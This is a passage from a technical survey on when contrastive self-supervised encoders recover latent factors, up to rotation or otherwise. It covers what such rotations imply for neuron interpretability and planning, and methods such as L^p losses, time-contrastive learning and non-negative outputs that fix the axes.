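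A score of 0.06 also suggests that the encoder did much more than shrink the varying coordinates, because keeping only the fixed factor in linear form would have given an average of about 0.33 over the three factors. The encoder may have wound latitude around the output sphere in a long curve. Both members of a pair would then have the same representation and the outputs would still be spread out, but a linear regression could not recover latitude.

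### A corrected loss and a better architecture

The corrected loss draws the negatives from the anchor's own latitude, so latitude no longer helps to identify the positive and the encoder has to use longitude. Zaliaduonis and colleagues prove that every rotation of the globe minimises this loss. Other maps also minimise it. For example, twisting each circle of latitude by a different angle leaves all comparisons within a circle unchanged.

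R² rose only to between 0.60 and 0.65, possibly because the corrected loss never compares different latitudes. An encoder that folded the southern hemisphere onto the northern one, returning (|u|, v), would have the same loss as one that returned (u, v). Its R² would be 1 for both coordinates of v and 0 for u, an average of 0.67.

The corrected loss is also hard to use in practice, because choosing the negatives requires knowing which factors stay fixed. Several augmentations of the same image can serve as a substitute, but every anchor then needs its own set of negatives, which takes a lot of memory. Zaliaduonis and colleagues present the loss mainly as a theoretical diagnostic.

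Changing the encoder's architecture helped more. An encoder with the structure of the inverse mixing function reached an R² of at least 0.88 with the ordinary loss, because it could not represent most of the distorted solutions. Architecture can therefore compensate for poor pairs, but this requires detailed knowledge of the mixing function, which nobody has for photographs.

The researchers looked for a weaker version of the effect on CIFAR-10. They used SimCLR to train a convolutional network, a vision transformer and a plain fully connected network of similar size. The convolutional network, whose structure fits images best, gave the most accurate classifier under all three sets of augmentations, and the fully connected network gave the least accurate. The gap widened when they removed cropping. This agrees with the theory, but convolutional networks classify images well for many reasons,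 and accuracy does not measure how well a network recovers the latent factors.

### Recovering the unchanged factors as a block

Engineers usually choose augmentations that leave an image's meaning intact, because they want the encoder to discard the factors that vary. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) calls the unchanged factors "content" and the varying ones "style". It proves that an encoder can recover the content as a block, meaning that its output is an invertible function of all the content factors and does not depend on style.

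Their objective is the squared distance between the members of a pair minus the entropy of the outputs, which InfoNCE approximates when there are many negatives. The encoder returns as many numbers between 0 and 1 as there are content factors. The proof has four steps:

1. Some encoder achieves the best possible value of both terms. It extracts the content and then applies Darmois's ranking construction, which makes the outputs uniform. Content is identical within a pair, so the distance is zero, and the uniform distribution has the highest entropy.
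2. Any other optimal encoder must therefore also have zero distance within pairs and uniform outputs.
3. Its output cannot depend on style. Otherwise some pairs would differ in the relevant style factor and their outputs would differ too.
4. A smooth function that turns the distribution of the content into a uniform one cannot merge different contents, so it is invertible.

The first step also explains why the guarantee is only nonlinear. Darmois's construction scrambles the content factors, yet the result is optimal.

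In exchange, the theorem makes much weaker assumptions about the data. The factors can have almost any smooth distribution and can depend on one another, and content can influence style. Each style factor has to change in only some of the pairs.

In simulations with five content and five style factors, a nonlinear regression on the representation predicted content with an R² of 1.00 and style with an R² of 0.07. When style also depended on content, the scores were 0.99 and 0.80. Much of the style could then be predicted from content alone, so the higher style score does not show that the encoder kept style information.

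Von Kügelgen and colleagues then created Causal3DIdent, which extends 3DIdent to seven object classes and makes some factors depend on others. They compared real augmentations with changes to the true factors. The table shows accuracy for object class and R² for the other factors.

| How the members of a pair differ | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hues changed | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
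| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Large crops | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 |

As predicted, the encoder mostly discarded what the augmentation changed. Colour distortion removed information about hue, and cropping removed information about position. No augmentation changes the object's class, so the encoder should always have kept it. But with small crops alone, class accuracy was 0.14, which is chance level for seven classes. This was another case of feature suppression: the encoder retained the background's hue perfectly, and that was enough to identify the positive. With colour distortion added, hue no longer identified the positive, and class accuracy rose to 1.00.

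Von Kügelgen and colleagues give several reasons why the theory does not fit augmentations exactly. Colour distortion produces colour combinations that the renderer could never create, which adds factors outside the model. Augmentations also tend to change several factors together, and class is discrete, but the theory assumes continuous factors.

Recovery also depends on the encoder's number of outputs. In simulations, an encoder with too few outputs retained a mixture of some of the content, while one with too many also encoded style in the spare outputs, since this increases entropy. On real images, the number of content factors is unknown and depends on the augmentations.

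### Recovering both blocks

An encoder can recover both blocks with linear precision if it has two kinds of pairs. Hua, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SplitJEPA*, prove this for Gaussian factors. In one kind of pair every factor varies, as in Klindt and colleagues' theorem for LeJEPA. These pairs establish that the representation is Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q. In the other kind, the content c stays fixed and only the style s changes. If we divide the representation into blocks of the same sizes as c and s, the first block is

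r₁ = A₁₁c + A₁₂s.

Training also requires r₁ to be the same for both members of a pair with shared content. The two values of r₁ differ by A₁₂(s − s̃), so A₁₂ must be zero if the changes in style cover every direction. Because the rows of Q are perpendicular and have length 1, A₁₁ must then be orthogonal and A₂₁ must be zero. Content and style are therefore separate, and each is recovered up to its own orthogonal transformation.

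The changes have to cover combinations of factors as well as each factor alone. If a robot's camera angle and lighting always changed together in a fixed proportion, some combination of the two would never change, and the encoder could encode it as content. The result also holds approximately. If the average squared difference in r₁ within such pairs is at most ε, and the mean squared change in style is at least μ in every direction, then the size of A₁₂ (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is at most √(ε/μ), which is 0.1 when ε = 0.01 and μ = 1.

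### Factors that vary by different amounts

Real augmentations rarely divide factors neatly into fixed and varying ones. A heavy crop changes an object's position a lot, a slight blur changes its sharpness a little, and neither changes its class. Rusak and colleagues therefore let each factor vary by its own amount. They keep the sphere and the uniform distribution of factors, but the density of a positive around its anchor is proportional to

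exp( −Σⱼ λⱼ(z̃ⱼ − zⱼ)² ).

A large λⱼ means that factor j changes little within a pair. Their loss, AnInfoNCE, replaces the dot product in InfoNCE with a weighted similarity,

s(x, x̃) = −Σⱼ λ̂ⱼ(fⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x̃))²,

and trains the weights λ̂ⱼ together with the encoder. If all the true weights are equal, this is Zimmermann and colleagues' setting, and very large weights for some factors approximate the division into content and style.

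The optimal similarity again matches the density ratio of the pairs, and rotating two factors into each other changes that ratio unless the factors have the same weight. This gives the block-orthogonal guarantee, with one block for each distinct weight.

The theorem also covers hard negatives if they follow a distribution of the same form around the anchor. The encoder then depends on the difference between the weights of the positives and the negatives. The guarantee fails if this difference is zero for some factor, because that factor no longer helps distinguish the positive from the negatives.

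Rusak and colleagues first simulated ten factors. Five had a weight of 5, and the weight of the other five differed between experiments. At a weight of 25, for instance, the first five factors vary about 2.2 times as much as the others. Ordinary InfoNCE lost the more variable factors almost completely, with an R² near zero. AnInfoNCE recovered both groups well and learned nearly the correct weights. So a modest difference in variability can make InfoNCE drop factors, even when every factor varies.

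They then passed ten factors through a generative network trained on handwritten digits. When the weights ranged from 5 to 50, R² was 99.7% for AnInfoNCE and 77.4% for InfoNCE.

Experiments on photographs, where the true factors are unknown, used SimCLR's augmentations to make pairs. As a substitute for recovery, they measured how well a linear classifier could detect from the representation which augmentations had changed an image, a task on which guessing gives 50% accuracy.

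| Data | Loss | Detecting augmentations | Classifying images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | InfoNCE | 57.7% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | AnInfoNCE | 80.5% | 88.4% |
| ImageNet | InfoNCE | 74.4% | 68.2% |
| ImageNet | AnInfoNCE | 79.3% | 59.0% |

In the encoder without its projection head, AnInfoNCE retained more information about what the augmentations had changed, but classification became less accurate. The theorem applies to the output of the head, where classification accuracy on ImageNet fell from 57.7% to 26.7%.

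To find the cause, Rusak and colleagues returned to the digits and changed only how they made pairs. When they changed the true factors directly, AnInfoNCE reached an R² of 1 with no loss of accuracy. When they augmented the images instead, AnInfoNCE had an R² of 0.44 and an accuracy of 94%, while InfoNCE had an R² of 0.34 and an accuracy of 97%. They also estimated how the augmentations changed the latent factors. The changes did not follow the assumed distribution, and some had distributions with two peaks.

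Results on Causal3DIdent were similar. With augmented pairs, AnInfoNCE raised the R² of a nonlinear regression from 0.51 to 0.65 but lowered accuracy from 100% to 84%. With pairs made by changing the true factors, it raised R² from 0.24 to 0.94 without lowering accuracy. But the R² of a linear regression was only 0.38, although the theorem implies linear recovery. This may be because the dataset's factors depend on one another and are not uniform on a sphere.

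The conflict between recovery and accuracy disappeared on Causal3DIdent when the pairs used a single augmentation. With colour changes alone, AnInfoNCE improved both linear R² (from 0.22 to 0.56) and accuracy (from 90% to 98%). But using only colour changes is impractical for photographs, since it cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 90.9% to 48.6%. Rusak and colleagues suspect that combined augmentations need a more complex model than one weight per factor.

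Zhang and colleagues propose such a model for natural pairs. If a car is about to turn left or right, its future position has two likely values, and a distribution with a single peak around the present position can't fit both. Their method, AdaSSL, infers an additional variable from both members of the pair, which could represent the direction of the turn, and uses it to predict one representation from the other. A penalty limits how much information this variable carries, because otherwise it could encode the very representation being predicted. Zhang and colleagues report that AdaSSL recovers fine-grained features in images better than existing methods.

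### How the assumptions differ

| | Zimmermann and colleagues | Von Kügelgen and colleagues | Rusak and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes within a pair | All factors, equally | Style only | All factors, each by its own amount |
| Shape of the change | Von Mises–Fisher | Almost any smooth density | Gaussian-like, with unknown weights |
| Distribution of the factors | Uniform on a sphere | Almost any smooth density, dependence allowed | Uniform on a sphere |
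| Outputs needed | As many as there are factors | As many as there are content factors | As many as there are factors |
| What the encoder recovers | All factors | Content only | All factors |
| Up to | An orthogonal transformation | An invertible nonlinear map | A block-orthogonal transformation |

The theorems that guarantee recovery of all factors therefore require detailed assumptions about the pairs. The theorem that allows almost any distribution does not guarantee that the style factors are recovered or that the geometry of the content is preserved. None of the three theorems covers a typical SimCLR pipeline, where augmentations change several factors together and in irregular ways.

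### What real data cannot show

In *Position*, Reizinger and colleagues call the spherical latent space and the simple pair distributions unrealistic. They add that full recovery is guaranteed only if augmentations vary every degree of freedom in the data, which is also unlikely. Imperfect training affects recovery too, because encoders with nearly equal losses can represent different factors.

No large dataset of photographs has known latent factors, so it is hard to measure how much these violations matter for natural images. ImageNet-X is a partial substitute, but it labels such factors only as present or absent. Researchers therefore usually report classification accuracy on ImageNet, which tests only the factors that matter for class. If orientation is irrelevant to the class, an encoder that represents it will score no better than one that drops it. AnInfoNCE has lower accuracy than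 InfoNCE, but this does not show that it recovered the factors less well, or that InfoNCE recovered them.

Labels would not always show whether an encoder has recovered the true factors either, because the list of true factors can depend on the level of description. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit with four measurable quantities: temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and resistance and current determine the voltage, so temperature and current are enough to describe the circuit. An encoder that returns only these two loses no information, but existing scores cannot distinguish it from one that has dropped independent factors.

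## What an unknown rotation means for a single neuron

A neuron in an encoder's output layer is one coordinate of the representation. If the encoder recovers the factors up to an orthogonal matrix A, neuron i returns

rᵢ = Σⱼ Aᵢⱼzⱼ,

and the squares of its weights add up to 1. When the factors are independent and have variance 1, each weight is the neuron's correlation with that factor. The squared weight is the share of the neuron's variance that the factor explains.

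### The weights of one neuron

Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026), in *DSReg*, describe a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. Let z₁ be the cup's position and z₂ the knife's, and suppose the encoder rotates them through 30 degrees:

r₁ = 0.87z₁ + 0.5z₂ and r₂ = −0.5z₁ + 0.87z₂.

The cup explains 75% of the first neuron's variance and the knife 25%. In the second neuron the shares are reversed. At a rotation of 45 degrees, the cup and the knife each explain half of the variance in both neurons.

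With more factors, a rotation can spread each neuron's variance over many more of them. Suppose an encoder with 512 outputs recovers 512 factors and rotates them uniformly at random. A neuron's squared weights then average 1/512, so a typical weight is 1/√512 ≈ 0.044. For d factors, Zheng and colleagues put the MCC of a random rotation at about √(2 ln d/d), which is 0.156 for d = 512. A neuron's largest weight is slightly lower on average, at about 0.14. The factor with that weight explains only about 2% of the neuron's variance, and it takes more than 60 factors to explain half.

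The last column of the table assumes that the factors are Gaussian and that the neuron's value on the input is 3. Only about one input in 740 gives a higher value.

| Rotation | Largest weight | Share of variance | Average value of that factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100% | 3 |
| 30 degrees, two factors | 0.87 | 75% | 2.6 |
| 45 degrees, two factors | 0.71 | 50% | 2.1 |
| Random, 512 factors | about 0.14 | about 2% | about 0.4 |

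### What a rotation leaves intact

Distances, cosine similarities and linear predictions don't depend on A. A probe trained with a penalty on the sum of its squared weights is also unaffected, because a rotation preserves that sum. But a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which favours probes that use few neurons, does depend on A. Before a random rotation of 512 factors, a probe can read one factor with a single weight of 1. Afterwards, it needs 512 weights whose absolute values add up to about 18.

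Labels also let us change one factor at a time. If a probe predicts the cup's position from r with the weights w, moving the representation along w moves the cup and leaves the knife where it is. This depends on A being orthogonal. In the affine example from the first section, (2z₁ + z₂ + 1, z₁ + z₂), the weights (1, −1) predict the first factor perfectly, but moving the representation by (1, −1) changes the first factor by 2 and the second by −3. An orthogonal guarantee is therefore more useful than an affine one for editing a representation, even though both allow perfect linear prediction.

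*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) applies a similar idea to trained networks. It learns a rotation that aligns chosen high-level variables with coordinates of the rotated activations. Most of the axes moved during training, which suggests that the variables were spread over many neurons. The method requires supervision because someone has to specify the variables beforehand.

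### Planning in rotated coordinates

Klindt and colleagues proved that planning can also survive a rotation. A planner chooses a sequence of actions. Each action a moves the state z to a new one at a cost ℓ(z, a), and the final state adds a cost ℓ_T(z). The theorem assumes that the encoder returns Az and that, for every orthogonal matrix R,

ℓ(Rz, a) = ℓ(z, a) and ℓ_T(Rz) = ℓ_T(z).

A planner given only the representation then finds the same best actions, at the same expected cost, as one given the true factors. If a sequence of actions takes the true state through z₀, z₁, …, z_T, it takes the representation through Az₀, Az₁, …, Az_T. By assumption, each Azₜ has the same cost as zₜ, so every sequence of actions has the same expected cost in both descriptions, and the best sequence is the same.

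The condition on the costs is very strong. Any state can be rotated or reflected onto any other state at the same distance from the origin, so the costs can depend only on the state's distance from the origin. Even the cost of missing a fixed goal, ‖z − z*‖², violates the condition if the state rotates and the goal doesn't. Klindt and colleagues therefore let the goal rotate with the state. In practice, this means giving the robot a picture of the goal and encoding it too. Suppose the cup is at 1 and has to reach −1, while the knife stays at 0. With the 30-degree rotation, the start becomes (0.87, −0.5) and the goal becomes (−0.87, 0.5). Every point on the straight line between them still represents a state with the knife at 0, so the robot can plan the move without knowing which direction represents the cup.

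Klindt and colleagues tested straight-line plans on their simulated robot arm. For 30 pairs of start and goal images, they drew a straight line between the two representations, retrieved the nearest image at each step and scored the path by its length. The encoder trained on Gaussian joint angles produced paths about as short as those from a straight line through the true joint angles. The encoder trained on recorded movements, which had recovered the angles less accurately, produced longer paths.

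Problems start when an engineer writes a cost in terms of single coordinates. Suppose errors in the cup's position should count ten times as much as errors in the knife's, and the engineer writes 10r₁² + r₂². In terms of the true positions, this cost is

7.75z₁² + 7.79z₁z₂ + 3.25z₂².

The knife now counts more than three times as much as intended, and the cost also depends on the product of the two positions. Klindt and colleagues say their theorem covers quadratic costs written in learned coordinates, but they note that such a cost corresponds to a different one in the true factors. The planner would find the best actions for the cost as written, which is not the cost the engineer intended.

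The theorem also assumes that the effect of each action is known, whereas a real planner has to learn it. A rotation makes this learning harder for a sparse model, in which each predicted coordinate depends on only a few inputs, but not for a general linear model, which is still linear after rotation. Zheng and colleagues fitted sparse models to 64 recorded transitions in three simulated environments, allowing two inputs per coordinate. The control errors were 0.81, 1.45 and 1.24 when a random rotation had mixed the state, and 0.58, 1.10 and 0.85 after they applied their method for undoing it. Retrieval and full linear readouts were equally good in both cases.

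### What a rotation breaks

Researchers often name a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most. Under the 30-degree rotation, images that give the first neuron a value of 3 have, on average, the cup at 2.6 and the knife at 1.5. An observer might call this a "cup on the right" neuron and miss the knife's contribution. With 512 randomly rotated factors, even the factor with the largest weight is on average only about 0.4 standard deviations above its mean in images that give the neuron a value of 3, so those images may have nothing visible in common.

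In *Non-negative Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined the CIFAR-10 images that most strongly activated single output coordinates of a SimCLR model. The top images for one coordinate often came from quite different classes, such as deer and aeroplanes. The researchers attribute this largely to the rotation symmetry of the loss. The images are consistent with that explanation but don't prove it, since a coordinate could also respond to a feature the class labels don't capture, such as background colour.

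Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, cite evidence that automatic descriptions of neurons can score highly even on random structure, so a misleading name can look well supported. They also argue that if a rotated solution is equally good, it makes little sense to say that one coordinate stands for speech and another for music, because the rotated solution could blend the two. This is a good reason not to treat a neuron's name as a discovery about the data, but it is a weaker objection to describing one particular network. A is fixed once training ends, so "0.87 cup and 0.5 knife" accurately describes that neuron, and labelled images can confirm it.

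Changing one neuron changes more than one factor. If the robot's software raises r₁ by 1 and holds r₂ fixed, the cup moves by 0.87 and the knife by 0.5. To move only the cup by 1, the software has to raise r₁ by 0.87 and lower r₂ by 0.5. With 512 randomly rotated factors, raising one neuron by 1 shifts a typical factor by 0.044, and editing a single factor requires changing almost every neuron. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues propose that binary classification needs only affine recovery, steering a model needs separate blocks of related concepts, and editing a model's knowledge needs separate single elements. The cup example suggests that the last requirement is weaker when labels are available, because a labelled direction can replace an aligned neuron.

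Someone with very few labels has no such alternative. Zheng and colleagues trained encoders on two image datasets with eight factors each. For each factor, they used a handful of labels to choose the best single coordinate and fit a line to it. The R² was −0.08 on one dataset and −0.14 on the other, which is worse than predicting the average. A linear readout from the whole representation had an R² of 0.92 on both. After they undid the rotation, the single-coordinate scores rose to 0.88 and 0.90. The encoders had therefore kept the factors, but a few labels were not enough to read them from single neurons until the rotation was undone.

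A neuron's number also doesn't identify the same feature across training runs. If one run returns A₁z and another returns A₂z, the correlation between their seventh neurons is the dot product of the seventh rows of A₁ and A₂. For two independent random rotations of 512 factors, this correlation typically has a magnitude of about 0.044, so a name given to neuron 7 in the first run can't be carried over to the second.

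The runs can still be compared by fitting the map between them. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, did this for CLIP, SigLIP and FLAVA, which are image–text models with different architectures and training data. After they subtracted the average representation, a single orthogonal matrix fitted to images approximately mapped one model's image representations onto another's, and the same matrix also aligned their text representations. About 30% of the data was enough to fit it reliably. They also proved that if two models assign the same image–text similarities to a small but suitable set of examples, one orthogonal matrix must relate both their image encoders and their text encoders. A direction found in one model can therefore be mapped to another. These results don't show that one model's neurons are mixtures of the other's,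 because reordering neurons is also an orthogonal map.

### "Not guaranteed" does not mean "not so"

Under the recovery theorem, a neuron can mix several factors, but it need not. The identity matrix is orthogonal, so an encoder that keeps each factor in its own neuron has the same optimal loss as every rotated copy of it. The network's design and training determine which of these solutions it reaches.

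The best theoretical reason to expect neurons to mix factors is a symmetry argument. Suppose the encoder's last layer is a matrix W whose starting weights are independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero and equal variance. A rotated starting matrix RW is then exactly as likely as W. Rotating the output doesn't change the loss, so starting from RW rotates every later gradient for that layer by R and leaves the gradients for the other layers unchanged. Plain gradient descent therefore ends at the rotated version of the same solution. If every rotated start is equally likely, so is every rotated result, and the arithmetic for random rotations applies. With two factors, 29% of rotations still leave each neuron with at least 95% of its variance from one factor, but the chance of this is negligible with 512 factors.

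But the argument fails if any part of training treats the coordinates separately. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, scales each weight's step using that weight's past gradients, so rotating the initial weights no longer just rotates the result. A ReLU on the output, which replaces negative values with zero, also treats the axes differently from other directions. Such features give the layer a privileged basis, a coordinate system that the architecture, loss or training singles out. This makes alignment possible, but the favoured axes need not match the true factors.

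Measurements suggest that single neurons mix latent factors in encoders with unrestricted outputs. On 3DIdent, the unbounded encoder's MCC was close to that of a random rotation, and Zheng and colleagues got poor single-coordinate scores until they undid the rotation. These results come from particular encoders on rendered images, and the theorem does not imply that other encoders must behave the same way.

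The theorem also applies only to the layer on which the loss is computed. In SimCLR, this is the output of the projection head, which users discard. The proof does not show that the layer below the head recovers the factors up to a rotation, or that its neurons mix them.

Rotating a hidden layer usually changes what the network computes, because a nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately. A ReLU turns the hidden vector (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) through 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The next layer therefore can't undo the rotation by adjusting its weights, as it could without the ReLU. *A Theory of Contrastive Learning with Natural Images* (2026) proves a case of this for a network whose projection layer is frozen to a random orthogonal matrix. Even though the matrix mixes the final outputs, the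 contrastive loss can reach its minimum only if every filter in the first layer is a sinusoid, which responds to a single frequency.

This shows that an ambiguity in the output need not extend to the hidden layers, but it does not show that hidden neurons generally stand for single factors. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found mixed evidence. Randomly rotating a network's representation lowered accuracy even after retraining, yet different networks learned different neurons.

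### Which axes are the true ones?

In a simulation, the true factors are the variables the researcher used to generate the data. For natural data, a researcher has to justify choosing the positions of the cup and the knife as the factors over their scaled sum and difference, (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. If the two positions are independent Gaussian variables with equal variance, and positive pairs vary equally in every direction, both descriptions fit the data equally well. Zheng and colleagues point out that the information needed to choose between them must then come from outside the distribution of the factors. Independent non-Gaussian factors are an exception, because linear ICA can find their axes once the nonlinear mixing has been removed.

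One good reason to regard the positions of the cup and the knife as the true factors is that each has a simpler effect on the image than their sum does. Moving the cup changes the pixels around the cup, and moving the knife changes the pixels around the knife, but changing the sum while holding the difference fixed moves both objects and changes both sets of pixels. A second reason is that a hand can push the cup without touching the knife.

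Both reasons depend on how we observe and act on the scene. Suppose the robot has no camera but two sensors, one that measures the midpoint between the objects and one that measures the gap between them. The first then responds only to the sum of the positions and the second only to their difference, while moving a single object changes both readings. If the robot's gripper held both objects and could only shift them together or spread them apart, its actions would also favour the sum and difference over the separate positions.

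Joshi, Mueller and colleagues similarly hold that, in interpretability generally, identifiability describes what the available evidence can recover, not which entities exist. For example, testing whether a text's sentiment varies independently of its topic requires seeing one change while the other stays the same. The cup and the knife may be separate objects whatever sensors the robot has, but the robot could learn this only from observations or actions that affect one object and not the other.

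Sometimes the latent factors have no true axes to recover. If the cup can slide anywhere on a round table, any two perpendicular axes describe its position equally well. A robot may then need only a block-orthogonal guarantee, which keeps the cup's coordinates separate from the knife's.

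## Ways to fix the axes

Under the recovery theorem's assumptions, rotating the factors changes neither the distribution of the pairs nor the loss, so a method that finds the true axes has to use something that rotation changes. Researchers have tried the shape of the noise, extra information about each observation, limits on the outputs, the distribution of the factors, and the pixels that each factor affects.

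### A distance with axes

Zimmermann and colleagues also proved a theorem for factors that fill a box, or another convex body, instead of a sphere. The loss is still InfoNCE, but it scores two representations a and b by −δ(a, b)/τ, where δ is a distance, and the encoder's outputs lie in the same body as the factors. The theorem concerns the L^p distances,

δ(a, b) = (Σᵢ |aᵢ − bᵢ|^p)^(1/p),

and their p-th powers. With p = 2, this is the ordinary straight-line distance. With p = 1, it adds up the changes in the separate coordinates.

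Their Theorem 6 assumes that the factors are uniform in the body, that the density of a positive is proportional to exp(−λδ(z̃, z)), and that the loss uses the same distance as the pairs. If p is at least 1 but not equal to 2, every differentiable encoder that minimises the loss with infinitely many negatives recovers the factors up to a signed permutation and a rescaling. The proof has three steps:

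1. As on the sphere, the encoder's predicted distribution of partners must equal the true one. The distance from a point to itself is zero, so setting z̃ = z cancels the normalising constants. It follows that h preserves every distance up to a constant factor.
2. By a theorem that Mankiewicz proved in 1972, a map from one convex body onto another that preserves distances is affine.
3. After rescaling, the linear part of this map preserves L^p lengths. It therefore maps the unit ball, the set of all vectors of length at most 1, onto itself.

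The shape of the unit ball determines which maps remain. With two factors and p = 2, the ball is a disc, and every rotation maps a disc onto itself. With p = 1, it is a square with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1). A linear map of this square onto itself must send corners to corners, so it sends (1, 0) to one of the four corners and (0, 1) to one of the two on the other axis. The only such maps are the eight signed permutations. For every other p, the ball is a square with curved sides or rounded corners, or a square with sides parallel to the axes if p is infinite, and the same eight maps remain. Li and So (1994) proved the corresponding result for any number of dimensions.

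Each distance corresponds to a different kind of pair. A step of (1, 0) changes one factor, while a step of (0.71, 0.71) has the same Euclidean length but changes both. Gaussian noise makes the two steps equally likely. Laplace noise, which corresponds to p = 1, makes the second step 0.66 times as likely as the first when λ = 1. Pairs in which one factor usually changes much more than the others therefore reveal the axes.

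A loss that favors particular axes does not help if the noise between positive pairs is the same in every direction. In simulations with ten factors and unbounded outputs, MCC was 99.9% when both the noise and the loss used p = 3, but 43.8% when the same loss was used with Gaussian noise.

A second way to fix the axes is to restrict the encoder's outputs to a box. A square rotated by 45 degrees no longer fits inside its original outline. The only maps of a square onto itself that preserve straight-line distances are again the eight signed permutations, with coordinates measured from its centre. If the factors fill such a square and the outputs must fill it too, the encoder can only swap the factors or flip their signs, even when p = 2. Zimmermann and colleagues also suspect that the geometry of the box explains why box-shaped encoders had a high MCC with Gaussian pairs.

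One way requires knowing the shape of the noise, and the other requires knowing the region that the factors fill. Even a known region may not fix the axes. For example, the possible positions of a cup on a round table fill a disc, and confining the outputs to a disc would still allow every rotation.

### Side information

Another group of methods uses information that comes with each observation, such as the time of recording. Time-contrastive learning, introduced by Hyvärinen and Morioka in 2016, cuts a time series into segments and trains a classifier to recognise which segment an observation came from. The factors must be independent within each segment, and their distributions must differ between segments.

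Suppose position and colour are Gaussian with standard deviation 1 in segment 0. In segment 1, the standard deviation of position doubles, and in segment 2, that of colour does. The log-odds of segment 1 against segment 0 are then

log p(z | segment 1) − log p(z | segment 0) = (3/8)z₁² − log 2,

if all segments are equally long. The log-odds of segment 2 contain z₂² in the same way. By Roeder and colleagues' argument, a classifier that reproduces these odds must represent z₁² and z₂² up to an affine map. Linear ICA can then separate the two squares if they are independent over the whole recording. But a square does not show whether the object is left or right of the centre.

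The changes between segments fix the axes by stretching the round cloud of factors into an ellipse whose axes are position and colour. If every segment changed both standard deviations by the same amount, the cloud would stay round and the rotation would again be undetermined.

Permutation-contrastive learning, which Hyvärinen and Morioka introduced in 2017, works for series whose distribution stays the same. It trains a network to tell consecutive observations from randomly paired ones. If each factor develops independently, the log density ratio that the network has to fit is a sum with one term per factor. For Gaussian factors with correlations ρᵢ between consecutive observations, the part that links the two observations is

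Σᵢ ρᵢ zᵢz̃ᵢ / (1 − ρᵢ²).

If all factors have the same correlation between z and z̃, the term that couples z and z̃ is a multiple of their dot product, which stays the same when both vectors are rotated together. Unequal correlations distinguish the axes by giving the factors different weights, as in AnInfoNCE. Non-Gaussian changes from z to z̃, such as Laplace-distributed ones, also distinguish the axes.

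In 2019, Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner extended the idea to any auxiliary variable u, such as a time index or a class label. The network learns to distinguish true pairs (x, u) from shuffled ones. According to Zimmermann and colleagues' summary, the method can recover the factors if they are independent of one another once u is known and if their distributions change with u in sufficiently varied ways. Each learned coordinate is then an invertible function of one factor, though in some cases this requires a final linear separation.

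Zheng and colleagues point out that the stationary Gaussian world assumed in the theorem for LeJEPA has none of the asymmetries these methods rely on. Its distribution never changes, and both the factors and their changes are Gaussian, with the same correlation for every factor.

### Outputs that cannot be negative

Restricting the encoder's outputs can rule out rotations without extra data. In non-negative contrastive learning, Wang and colleagues pass the encoder's output through a ReLU, so no coordinate can be negative. Suppose two images have representations (1, 0) and (0, 1). Rotating both by 30 degrees gives (0.87, 0.5) and (−0.5, 0.87), and a ReLU cannot produce the second.

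Their guarantee concerns hidden classes instead of continuous factors. It assumes that the data contain m such classes, that a positive pair consists of two independent draws from one class, and that every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. With m outputs and the spectral contrastive loss, the best non-negative encoder is then unique up to the order and scale of its coordinates. Coordinate c is

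f_c(x) = P(c | x) / √P(c),

the probability that image x belongs to class c, divided by a constant.

To see why, recall that the spectral loss fits the density ratio of the pairs, which here requires

f(x)·f(x̃) = Σ_c P(c | x)P(c | x̃) / P(c).

If two images each belong entirely to a different class, their representations have a dot product of zero. If neither representation has negative entries, no coordinate can be positive in both. Each of the m unambiguous images, one per class, therefore has at least one positive coordinate that is zero for the others. There are only m coordinates, so each of these images has exactly one. Every other image's representation is determined by its dot products with these m images.

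The unambiguous images are essential. Suppose there are two equally common classes and every image has at least a 20% probability of belonging to each. All representations then lie at least 14 degrees from both axes, so an encoder can rotate them all together by up to 14 degrees in either direction without making any coordinate negative.

About 90% of the non-negative encoder's coordinates were zero for any given image, while SimCLR had almost no zeros. To test how much information subsets of coordinates hold, Wang and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to the projection head's output on ImageNet-100, using either all coordinates or a quarter of them.

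| Coordinates used | SimCLR | Non-negative version |
|---|---|---|
| All 2,048 | 66.8% | 68.9% |
| 512 chosen at random | 66.2% | 64.3% |
| 512 most active | 66.5% | 68.9% |

With SimCLR, the choice of coordinates barely affects how well the classifier does, as we would expect if a rotation had spread the information over all of them. With the non-negative encoder, the classifier does as well using the most active quarter of the coordinates as it does using all of them, and clearly worse using a random quarter.

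Another measure estimates how much information about the image each coordinate holds that no other coordinate does. For the ten best coordinates, this score rose from 0.008 to 0.059. The average over all coordinates was 0.005 for both encoders, so the improvement was limited to some of them.

The ReLU can also waste capacity. In one encoder, 86 of 512 coordinates were zero for every image. A modified gradient that lets such coordinates become nonzero helped on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but did worse than the plain ReLU on ImageNet-100.

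### Ordered coordinates

Tri-factor contrastive learning, which Zhang, Wang and Wang proposed in 2023, gives every coordinate its own trainable importance sᵢ. The similarity of two inputs becomes

Σᵢ sᵢ fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x̃),

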